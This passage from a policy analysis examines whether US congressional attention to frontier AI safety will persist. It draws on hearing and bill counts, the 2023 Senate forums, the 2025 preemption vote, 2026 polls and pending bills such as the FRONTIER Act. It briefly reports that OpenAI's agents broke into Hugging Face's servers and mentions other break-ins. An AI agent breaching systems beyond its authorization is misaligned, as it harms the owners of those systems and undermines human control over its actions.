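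*Lasting Legislation* (Kysar 2011) argues that temporary laws generally lack the benefits claimed for them and harm the legislative process. One supposed benefit is honest accounting, since Congress would have to face a program's full cost at each renewal. Repeated renewals also give lobbyists steady work and keep people coming to members for favors. The objection to temporary laws is weaker for rules on a technology that changes every few months, because a permanent law may be obsolete well within five years.

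Presidents and members have proposed a federal commission that would review agencies on a schedule and recommend which to end. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Sunset Commission* records that a House committee approved such a bill after President George W. Bush asked for one, but it went no further. Adler has suggested limiting how long a program can run on stopgap funding before it has to shut down. This would give missed deadlines consequences, but they would fall first on the people who use the programs, and members would probably waive the limit whenever it came near. He has also suggested moving all of some committees' work into an annual authorization on the defense model. That looks better suited to AI, provided one committee in each chamber were responsible for it.

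For frontier AI, which provisions expire matters more than whether any do. If the duty to test models or report incidents had an end date, companies that disliked it could wait for it to lapse, as the chemical program's history suggests. It would be safer to make those duties permanent and put the end date on something the companies want to keep, such as a shield against lawsuits or the override of state laws that one 2026 draft would grant for three years. The companies would then have to ask Congress to renew it, though Congress might still do so three months at a time.

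## Congress's attention to AI, 2016 to 2026

On 30 November 2016 Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired what people usually call the first congressional hearing devoted to AI. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, which was then less than a year old, was among the witnesses. Cruz now chairs the full Senate Commerce Committee. In September 2026 he was negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, but the talks stalled before his committee could vote on it.

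The fourth premise of the pessimistic argument is that congressional attention to frontier AI will follow the usual pattern of an early peak and a decline. Attention to AI as a whole has not done so yet, having jumped in 2023 and stayed high in 2025. The safety of frontier models got a lot of attention in 2023, apparently little in 2025, and a lot again from July 2026.

### Counting hearings, bills and laws

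The Policy Agendas Project's hearings file stops in 2021 and has no code for AI, so this section relies on narrower counts. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives the number of people who testified at AI hearings. The previous edition, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), counts bills and mentions of AI in committee reports.

Laws are harder to count. The 2025 edition counted 27 AI laws passed by Congress from 2016 to 2024. The 2026 edition used a different database and counted 25, although it covered an extra year. Both count a huge law with many AI sections as a single law. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Rathinam, 2025) instead counted the separate AI provisions inside each law and found 147 in just over five years.

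| What the source counts | Figures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at AI hearings (Stanford HAI) | 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023, 102 in 2025 | Private meetings, roundtables, the length of a hearing |
| AI bills introduced (Stanford HAI) | 171 in 2023, 221 in 2024 | Whether the sponsor expected the bill to pass |
| Mentions of AI in committee reports (Stanford HAI) | About 74 in 2021–22, 136 in 2023–24 | Whether AI was the report's main subject |
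| AI laws enacted (Stanford HAI) | 25 from 2016 to 2025 | AI sections inside larger laws |
| AI provisions enacted (Narayanan and Rathinam) | 147 from January 2020 to March 2025 | The importance of each provision |

The witness figures allow a rough estimate of AI's share of all hearings. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses, or 3.5 per hearing. At that rate, Congress held about 5 AI hearings in 2022, 37 in 2023 and 29 in 2025. If committees now hold roughly 1,000 hearings a year, AI accounted for about 0.5% of them in 2022, 4% in 2023 and 3% in 2025. In the 1971–2010 sample that Lewallen and colleagues used, energy accounted for 4.3% of hearings and science and technology for 1.4%. The AI shares could easily be wrong by half, because the witness rate comes from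 one subcommittee's hearings and because Stanford and the Policy Agendas Project define a hearing's subject differently.

Members of Congress introduced 221 AI bills in 2024, roughly 3% of all bills if the total was near the long-run average of 6,600 a year. Four of the AI bills, or 1.8%, became law that year. That rate is not unusually low, since Congress passes only a few percent of bills on any subject.

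The witnesses who testify to Congress about AI have changed too. Companies supplied 13% of them in 2017 and 2018 and 37% in 2025, while the share from government fell from 35% to 10% and the share from academia fell from 26% to 15%. Committees without their own technical staff now rely more on the firms they might regulate.

### What the hearings were about

Stanford sorts witnesses at congressional AI hearings by subject. Of the roughly 420 people who testified from 2017 to 2025, 113 (27%) spoke at hearings on AI governance in general, 74 (18%) on national security and defense, and 39 on finance. Stanford has no separate category for frontier models, so testimony about them is probably spread across several.

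The online tracker *Hearings* lists 40 committee meetings from March 2025 to May 2026 whose title or committee name includes AI. Of these, 25 were hearings clearly about AI. Some of the other 15 are listed only because a House subcommittee has "artificial intelligence" in its name, including one about adding seats to the Supreme Court and another about the stone slab industry. The rest are meetings on bills whose listed titles show no connection to AI.

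| Main subject, judging by the title | Hearings |
|---|---|
| Jobs, workplaces and schools | 6 |
| Uses in health care, finance, communications and industry | 5 |
| China | 4 |
| National AI policy in general | 4 |
| Chatbots | 2 |
| Data centers and electricity | 2 |
| Copyright | 1 |
| AI and biological threats | 1 |
| Preemption of state laws | 0 |

Only the December 2025 hearing on biological threats was plainly about a catastrophic danger from AI. The two chatbot hearings came soon after a widely reported teenage suicide linked to an AI companion, so they belong mostly under children's safety.

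Hearing titles are a crude guide, because members can ask about frontier models at a hearing on the White House's AI plan. The tracker is also incomplete. It lists 12 AI hearings for the last ten months of 2025, while Stanford's witness count implies about 29 for the whole year. It also omits roundtables, including one in April 2026 where members of a House subcommittee met to discuss AI's potential and ended up airing existential fears (Rep. Min's office, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). Still, missing entries can't fully explain a gap of 25 to 1.

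The House Education and Workforce Committee held all six hearings on jobs and schools as a series called "Building an AI-Ready America". Because committees work in parallel, the total number of hearings can stay high while no committee spends time on the models OpenAI or Anthropic is training.

### The agenda before ChatGPT

Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, analyzed 63 strategic documents on AI that the federal government published or collected between 2016 and 2020, before the public took much notice of the technology. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), he used Kingdon's account of policy windows to ask what kind of agenda was forming. He considered whether it was traditional innovation policy, in which experts and companies pursue economic growth and national strength, or a newer approach that starts from social goals and gives the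 public a say.

He found a great deal of talk about ethics, perhaps more than with any earlier technology, but it seldom led to specific proposals. The events and statistics that the documents cited as reasons to act were overwhelmingly about the economy and foreign rivals. Most of the proposed solutions were also traditional, such as research money, shared data and a larger technical workforce. Some ethical aims remained because they served the traditional ones. For example, the documents treated trustworthy AI as a way to get more people to buy and use it. Nearly all the documents called for public participation, but their concrete recommendations mostly named experts from industry or government.

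Schiff tentatively suggests that privacy did better than inequality because officials thought technology could fix it, and because measures against inequality might conflict with the goal of innovation. He also suggests that individual agencies tended to fall back on their usual methods when they turned broad statements into policy. The study covers the whole federal government, so it does not measure Congress's attention, but the laws Congress went on to enact seem to follow much the same pattern.

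Of the 147 provisions that Narayanan and Rathinam counted, 111 were in annual defense authorization acts, and the other 36 were spread over 19 laws. The National AI Initiative Act, an AI research bill inside the fiscal 2021 defense act, also wrote a definition of AI into federal law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Narayanan and Rathinam found that most of the provisions order studies or assessments, fund research and training, bring people together, or tell an agency to write further guidance. Very few set requirements that an AI system has to meet. Security was the most common risk the provisions dealt with, as one would expect when most of them are in defense acts.

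Congress has kept adding AI provisions to defense acts. The five acts in the period had about 22 each, and the fiscal 2026 act has 37, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*. One of the 37 bans the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI from Pentagon systems. The act comes closest to the concerns of September 2026 in the remit of the Pentagon's new steering committee, which includes systems that approach artificial general intelligence. The committee's duties end on 31 December 2027. The House passed its version of the next defense act in July, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

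### The forums, the roadmap and the task force

Frontier AI first became a major subject in Congress in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. On 16 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most powerful models. In September the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a framework, though not a bill, that included licensing and an independent oversight body.

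Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic majority leader, wanted to move faster than the committees and held nine private meetings, which he called AI Insight Forums, between September and December. Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and others joined union and civil rights leaders at the first, and more than 60 senators came to listen. Schumer said everyone raised a hand when he asked whether government had a role in regulating AI. Later forums covered jobs, elections, privacy, copyright and national security, and one dealt with long-term risks.

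The forums were closed to the press and the public, and senators at the first one had to submit their questions in writing. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that billionaires were lobbying Congress in private. Hawley saw no reason to ask the heads of giant companies for advice on rules for their own industry. Schumer defended the closed format, arguing that people speak more frankly in private, which is probably true.

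Because the forums were closed, they also left no public record of the discussion beyond written statements, so a later staff member cannot check what a chief executive promised there, as they could with a hearing transcript. The forums also took the subject away from the committees, the only bodies that can mark up a bill. The usual counts leave the forums out because they were not hearings, so the official figures understate how much time senators gave AI in 2023.

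In May 2024, eight months after the first forum, Schumer and three colleagues, Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democrat Martin Heinrich, published a roadmap based on the forums. Its most specific proposal was to raise federal spending on non-defense AI research to at least $32 billion a year. It also encouraged committees to work out when the government should require testing of frontier models before release. The roadmap contained no bill text and set no deadline, leaving the work to the committees that Schumer had tried to speed up.

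The House went more slowly. In February 2024 its leaders appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, led by two Californians, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu. Its report in December 2024 had 66 findings and 89 recommendations. The task force preferred to let existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields, one step at a time. The report came out two weeks before that Congress ended, so no committee had time to act on it.

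Neither effort led directly to a law on frontier AI, but both gave some members a year or more of instruction in the subject. Obernolte and Lieu each had a leading AI bill in 2026. Young was still promoting his bill to give the government's AI testing institute a legal basis.

### The vote on state laws

Congress's biggest fight over AI in 2025 was about whether states could regulate it. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into that year's tax and spending bill because special budget rules let the Senate pass that bill with a simple majority. Senator Ted Cruz tried to make the moratorium comply with those rules by tying it to federal broadband money.

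Governors and state attorneys general of both parties objected to the moratorium, as did children's safety groups. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz on a shorter version and then withdrew her support. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it.

Senators were less united than the vote margin suggests. Many Republicans had been ready to accept a moratorium until the compromise collapsed, and Cruz himself voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. Supporters tried again with the annual defense bill and failed, according to *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025). President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws. Lau and colleagues report that governors and members of both parties criticized the order.

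The decade's most dramatic floor vote on AI kept the states free to pass their own laws but added no federal oversight. Members who want federal rules on frontier models must now negotiate with colleagues who will accept such rules only if they override state laws.

Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, included only one enacted law as of 3 August 2026, the 2025 law on intimate images posted without consent, which also covers AI-generated fakes. Two other narrow bills each passed one chamber. In July 2025 the House passed a bill for a trial of AI at the consumer product safety agency, according to the tracker, and the Senate passed a bill to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, according to JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026*. AI bills can evidently pass a chamber if they are small or address a harm that almost nobody will defend.

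### Summer and autumn 2026

In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of a broad AI bill that would override some state laws for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

OpenAI then disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. On 23 July, House members unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government restrict risky models or shut them down (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The incident pushed members toward legislation, whereas the Tempe crash had helped opponents of the self-driving car bill.

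The larger alarm followed in September, when current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that their companies' products might threaten human survival. By mid-month members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Hawley and Blumenthal pressed their leaders for a vote on a testing program, and Lieu promoted a kill-switch bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Solender (2026) points out in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the parties now cooperate most often in a crisis.

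House Speaker Mike Johnson indicated that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election. Trump called the warnings a "hoax". Republican senators held their weekly policy lunch on the day Hawley and Blumenthal's letter became public, and several told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation there in any depth.

The most promising talks were in the Senate, because they included the majority leader, John Thune. He and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had got an AI bill through committee in the previous Congress, and Cruz was working with them on a successor. But Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the talks, and she opposed both a light-touch approach and overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. By 29 September the talks had stalled and Cruz had given up on a committee vote before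 the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

The same day, Johnson joined Trump and the heads of the AI companies for lunch at the White House. He praised the industry's statement of principles and said that Congress would keep deliberating, but he did not commit to any legislation. Meanwhile, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set binding standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in immediate danger.

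Cruz objected, which was enough to stop it. He said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, that he would prefer a role for "independent judges", and that a federal standard had to deal with the state laws. He also said Congress should not legislate hastily, a reasonable concern given that the bill did not yet have a number.

Scarce attention explains only part of this failure. The election calendar left less time, and Republican leaders had other priorities. But Warner's request would have taken almost no floor time if nobody had objected, and Cruz objected to the bill's contents. In September 2026 the members who mattered most had noticed frontier AI but disagreed about it. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, told reporters that the Senate should take up the subject after the election, or return earlier if a catastrophe happened first. By early December, Congress had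 still not passed a law on frontier AI.

### One spike, a plateau or repeated peaks

Congress's attention to AI as a whole has stayed on a plateau since 2023, at least through 2025. In 2025 the number of witnesses at AI hearings was 22% below its 2023 peak but still more than five times the 2022 figure. The number of bills was still rising in 2024. Hearings on recombinant DNA, by contrast, almost stopped after a single year's spike. The pattern for AI fits Downs's claim that attention to an issue settles above its old level after the first excitement.

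Congress's attention to frontier safety is better described as two peaks with a dip between them. The yearly counts stop before the recent second peak, and hearing titles are the only real evidence of how deep the dip was. If the pattern is right, the second premise of the pessimistic argument, that attention falls after an early peak, held for frontier safety after 2023. The fourth premise held only in part, because attention returned within three years, when the companies' own models and employees gave Congress new reasons to worry.

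Members were also better prepared during the second peak. In May 2023 Congress had hardly any bill text on frontier models to vote on. By September 2026 it had at least four bipartisan efforts, and most of their sponsors had worked on the subject during the first peak or soon after it. Members had done the kind of preparation in the quiet years that Kingdon's theory emphasizes, but it did not produce agreement on preemption or a majority leader willing to commit a week of floor time.

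Most of what Congress enacted on AI from 2016 to 2026 consists of instructions to federal agencies, above all the Pentagon. None of it requires a company to test a frontier model before release, or to tell the government when one of its models breaks into someone else's servers.

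## Whether frontier AI will fade like earlier issues

Congress's attention to frontier safety faded after 2023 and came back in 2026. The fourth premise of the pessimistic argument now depends on whether that attention will fade again. AI as a whole will probably stay on the agenda, but frontier safety is a narrower subject and could drop off even while members discuss AI every week.

### Incidents every few months

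Recombinant DNA left the agenda partly because nothing went wrong, and several of the scientists who had raised the alarm ended up lobbying against the bills. With AI, the evidence of risk has so far grown. Between July and October 2026 the public learned of several break-ins and of the false tip in Philadelphia, and employees of the leading companies gave their warnings in September. Each new model can also do things the previous one could not, so people who expect attention to last expect new incidents to renew it.

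By Birkland's criteria, though, these were weak focusing events. His criteria call for harm to a particular community that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip after 72 days, and the tip had hurt nobody. Companies also disclosed most of the incidents themselves. If a firm concludes that searching its own logs mainly brings bad publicity, it may search less, and Congress would then hear of fewer incidents even if just as many happened.

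Repeated alarms can also wear people out. Gallup (2022) found that 55% of voters called gun policy extremely important to their vote shortly after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. Four months later the share had dropped by 17 points. Congress had passed a gun law about a month after the shooting, so some voters may have thought the problem was being dealt with. By autumn, members would have felt much less pressure to pass it.

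A warning about human survival followed by an uneventful year could have a similar effect, especially since President Trump has already called the warnings a hoax. Much depends on whether AI incidents get worse. Companies have disclosed data breaches for two decades, yet Congress has never passed a general law requiring them to notify the victims. People got used to breaches of roughly the same kind, but they would be less likely to get used to AI incidents that did more damage each time.

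### People with a lasting stake

Downs thought an issue was prone to fade if most people did not suffer from it. AI fits that description less and less. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worried in September 2026 that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), a Gallup report, found that seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data center in their area, and 48% strongly oppose one. Unions, electricity customers and people who live near building sites will still care about AI in months without a model safety incident.

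But few of these people have a direct stake in how OpenAI tests a model before release. A member of Congress can respond to an angry town meeting with a bill on electricity rates, without mentioning frontier models. States and localities also control much of what data center opponents want changed, including zoning. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia all ran on hard-line positions against data centers. Much of the pressure may therefore fall on governors and city councils instead of Congress.

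Data centers are also the part of AI policy that most divides the parties in Congress. Newsweek rated every member from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster) on five aspects of AI. Its *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that the parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but that on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. If the new majority makes data centers its main AI issue, it will be working on the one where Republican votes are hardest to get. Frontier safety looks easier to agree on, but fewer voters are demanding it.

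Judging by the titles of their hearings, committees were already neglecting frontier safety before the summer of 2026. The total number of AI hearings could hold steady at a healthy level through 2028 even if almost none of them dealt with frontier models.

### Being worried and making it a priority

Polls from autumn 2026 asked different questions, which is why their results seem to contradict one another. The table draws on Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the AP-NORC poll described in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026), and the NBC News exit poll cited in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026).

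| Poll | What people answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows AI down | 86% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| AP-NORC, October | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| NBC exit poll, November | AI and data centers played a crucial or major part in how they voted for Congress | 56% |
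| Gallup, September | "Advancement of computers/technology" is the country's most important problem | 1% |

Quinnipiac, AP-NORC and NBC asked people specifically about AI, while Gallup asks an open question and records whatever comes to mind. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% inflation and 10% immigration. Gallup has no separate category for AI, so someone who feared losing a job to it might be counted under unemployment, which also stood at 1%. Gallup also began its September interviews on the 1st, so some people will have answered before they heard the employees' warnings. Even so, the figure for technology was below 0.5% in six of the first seven months of 2026. In July, that meant fewer than about six of the 1,200 people interviewed (Gallup, 2026).

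Voters' priorities for the new Congress show the same gap. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about eight in ten voters want lowering the cost of living to be one of Congress's highest priorities, and about seven in ten want the same for ending the war with Iran. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war ranked highest in a Gallup poll before the election.

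Public worry about AI seems durable. Hickok and Rotenberg, who campaign for AI regulation, cite Pew Research Center figures showing that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 52% were in June 2026. Nearly all of that rise came in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and the figure has hardly moved since. Congressional hearings on AI as a whole have plateaued in much the same way.

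With public opinion like this, members can safely act but have little reason to hurry. A senator risks little by voting for mandatory testing, since 86% of voters favor independent standards, but a majority leader also risks little by never scheduling the vote, as long as voters are thinking about prices. A low ranking matters less for committees, which routinely oversee subjects that almost nobody would name to Gallup, such as weather satellites.

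### What members learned from the election

In April 2026, only 6% of the senior congressional staff in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) put AI or data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters in the midterms, against 93% for inflation. The November results must have surprised many of them. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points to exit polls in which a majority called data centers a top issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. Most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats, though most Republicans who opposed them stayed with their party.

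Newsweek also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had booster scores, but that figure is hard to interpret without the share among Republicans who won. If 80% of all House Republicans had booster scores, about 12 of the 15 losers would be expected to have them even if AI had no effect on the vote. In the Senate, only two of the five defeated Republican incumbents had booster scores.

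Members will draw conclusions anyway, and those who believe a colleague lost a seat because of AI will give the issue their attention. Their conclusions may well be about data centers, since the campaign advertisements attacked those.

### Whether the public leads Congress on AI

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Daniel Schiff (2024) tested whether members of Congress follow the public on AI. He collected about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, members' tweets about AI, and *New York Times* articles that mentioned AI, all from 2017 to 2019. He counted them by week and used keywords to mark whether each one dealt with innovation and the economy, ethics, or competition between countries.

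His first model compared two series at a time within the same week, allowing for how each series moved on its own. When public tweets rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their normal variation, members of Congress sent about 1.5 more tweets on AI than their usual 6.7, an increase of 22%. A one-standard-deviation rise in members' tweets went with only 2.4% more tweets from the public. More coverage in the *Times* went with 13% more tweets from Congress. Another model, which analyzed all three series together and looked at effects over the following weeks, gave similar results, with public tweets accounting for 9 to 10% of the variation in Congress's tweets on AI.

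The link between public tweets and members' tweets varied by subject. Public tweets about innovation and the economy were associated with a 20% rise in members' tweets on that theme. For ethics the rise was 13%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.15), and for international competition there was almost no rise. Yet ethics grew from almost nothing to about half of members' tweets about AI, while its share of public tweets rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%. Members must have picked up the theme mainly from other sources, perhaps researchers, advocacy groups or each other.

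That finding partly supports both views of frontier safety. Public attention may mostly push Congress toward jobs and prices, as the skeptics would expect. But members also took up a concern that people tweeting about AI hardly mentioned, so their attention to safety could last if experts keep raising the issue.

Schiff warns that his results do not prove causation, since a news event could have influenced both the public and Congress in the same week. People who tweet with an #AI hashtag are not typical voters. Tweeting takes a member almost no effort, and an extra tweet or two from a body of 535 people is a much smaller response than a hearing. The data end three years before ChatGPT, and Schiff notes that safety became prominent as a separate theme only later.

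### Rival business and industry money

In 2027 AI will compete for Congress's attention with subjects that voters rank higher and with a long list of matters that Congress must deal with. The Section 702 surveillance program faces its practical deadline in March, and the drug fees expire in September. The House Energy and Commerce Committee handles drug fees, privacy, self-driving cars and consumer protection for AI, so one chair must choose among them. Democratic chairs also want to investigate the administration, although only about four in ten voters call that a high priority. From late 2027 the presidential race will take up many senators' time and make each party less willing to give the other a success.

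However, committees can work in parallel, and an investigation of the administration can be about AI. Touchberry (2026) observed in September, in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, that the parties are also divided internally over AI. These divisions make coalitions across party lines possible, but leaders tend to avoid votes that split their own members.

Industry money could make members hesitate to act at all. Leading the Future, a political committee whose main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It campaigns against what it regards as excessive regulation, especially by the states. On the other side, the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

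Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that pro-AI committees "struggled to turn spending into victories". South Carolina's Republican senator took $4.5 million in AI money, the most of any candidate according to Newsweek, and lost to an opponent whose ads attacked her over data centers.

This weakens the threat, but one bad year does not remove it. Republicans lost across the country for many reasons, and a committee that supports candidates in both parties can find better ones in 2028. Money also has an effect that election results do not show, because a member who expects a few million dollars of hostile advertising may decline to sponsor a bill. The cryptocurrency industry's committees spent heavily in 2024, and in 2025 Congress passed the industry's favored law on stablecoins (digital tokens that track the dollar). AI companies might still get a similar result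 from the new Congress, particularly on preemption.

### Testing without a statute

Meanwhile, the executive branch has started to do some of the oversight itself. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration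 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

Government testing of frontier models may take pressure off Congress, as agency action has done before. Guidelines from the National Institutes of Health made a recombinant DNA law seem less urgent, and federal guidance probably did the same for self-driving cars. A Republican senator who dislikes regulation can now tell a worried constituent that the government already tests these models. That matters because a bill will need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate.

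The comparison has limits, because the advisory committee on recombinant DNA met in public and scientists could follow its reasoning, whereas nobody outside the administration can tell what a model must do to pass the current tests, or why Commerce changed its mind about Anthropic's models in 19 days. An AI company may come to prefer a statute, which would at least give it a published standard and a way to appeal. Senator Hawley treats the informal testing as a reason to write it into law.

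The secrecy also gives the new Democratic chairs something specific to investigate. They can ask for the test results, the names of the officials who decided, and any contacts with the companies. The administration may refuse, and a subpoena fight could last most of 2027. The inquiry might keep Congress's attention on AI without teaching members much about the models, because the obvious political question is whether the president favored some firms over others. Part of it would also fall to Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs, which oversee export controls but don't usually deal with AI safety.

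The testing program probably lowers the chance of a statute while Trump is president and raises the chance that Congress keeps asking questions. Because the program rests on voluntary agreements and export law, it could disappear quickly under the next administration, leaving Congress with only its questioning.

### Signs to look for

| What to watch | If attention to frontier AI lasts | If it fades |
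|---|---|---|
| Hearings in months without an incident | Committees still question officials and companies about testing and security | Frontier models come up only in passing, at hearings on power bills, jobs or children |
| The next incident as serious as those of July 2026 | Members respond faster and pick up existing bills | It gets less response than in 2026 |
| The inquiry into the testing framework | Committees obtain the documents and use them to draft a law | It turns into a dispute about Trump and ends there |
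| Gallup's open question | Technology reaches several percent and stays there | It drops back below 1% |
| The experts who gave the September warnings | They repeat them with new evidence | Some withdraw them, as biologists did in 1977 |

The last row differs from the others because declining attention might not be a failure of oversight. If the experts changed their minds for good reasons, Congress would be right to move on.

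The first half of 2027 will be a poor test. A new majority holds hearings on nearly everything it could not raise before, so AI will get some whether or not the interest is deep. The spring of 2028 will be a better test, because by then the new chairs will have used up the topics that most easily make headlines and the presidential primaries will be under way. If a committee is still holding routine sessions on frontier models at that point, that would be good evidence against the fourth premise.

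## What the proposals for 2027 would leave in place

The fifth premise of the pessimistic argument is that Congress will put nothing in place to keep oversight of frontier AI going once interest falls. Several members have plans that could prove it wrong. To compare them, suppose that Congress passes one in July 2027, loses interest during 2028 and never votes on the subject again. The test is what would still be working at the end of 2030. By then a new president will have been in office for almost two years, and the Commerce Department, which would run most of these programs, will almost certainly have a new secretary.

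The sponsors may change their bills when they reintroduce them in January, but the current texts show what they have been willing to propose.

### The June draft and its three-year clause

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote the broadest plan, the June 2026 discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in law. Large developers would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and let licensed private verifiers inspect their work. These are developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) found that these provisions closely follow the frontier safety laws of California, New York and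 Illinois.

The draft would authorize $100 million a year for the center for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. It would also let the center charge fees to verifiers and large developers and spend them "without further appropriation". The fees would protect the center better than the authorization, because the center could keep paying its staff even if the appropriations committees overlooked it.

The center would owe Congress a yearly report on its budget, its staffing gaps and any new model abilities that matter for national security. From January 2028 it would also report each year on safety incidents and on gaps in its own legal powers. A committee with a few experienced staff could learn most of what it needed from these reports.

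The center, the transparency rules, the audits and the override of state laws would all expire three years after enactment, which in this example means July 2030. Companies would have a year to publish their first frameworks and hire verifiers, so those duties would last only about two years. The override has no such delay, so states could not enforce their own laws during the first year, when much of the federal replacement would not have started.

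Only the whistleblower protection has no end date. It covers people who report violations of federal AI law, including to a member of Congress. But after July 2030 the draft's own rules would be gone, so employees would have far fewer violations to report.

Whether the three-year clause would bring Congress back depends on who would be hurt if the override lapsed. The three state laws would probably become enforceable again, so companies would want the override renewed. Roll Call reported that the override would also displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks. Companies would therefore have a stronger reason to lobby for renewal than the chemical industry had when its security program expired in 2023.

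The companies have less reason to want the audits. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry complaints about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime". In 2030 the companies would probably ask Congress to renew the override alone. Members who wanted audits could refuse to renew the override without them, and the verifiers, whose business would be the audits, would remind members of the original bargain. Members from California, New York and Illinois might prefer to let the whole law lapse and rely on their own states.

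The clause would therefore probably force Congress to return to the subject, but Congress might only pass a series of short extensions, as it has with the law on sharing information about cyberattacks. Those extensions would leave the draft's definitions unchanged, because the center could only recommend changes to them. Still, a lapse would do less harm here than in most programs, since oversight would return to the states.

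### The FRONTIER Act

In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, which *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) identifies as H.R. 9925. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft. It has no three-year clause, so its duties and its override of state laws would be permanent.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers. Any company that trains a model above the computing threshold is a frontier developer. A large developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A new under secretary for AI security at the Commerce Department would write the rules and receive the reports.

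Some of the duties would run without any help from that official, while others could not start until the official acted.

| Duty | Who has it | What the under secretary must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on the risks of each new model | All frontier developers | Nothing |
| Report serious safety incidents within 72 hours | All frontier developers | Set up a confidential channel |
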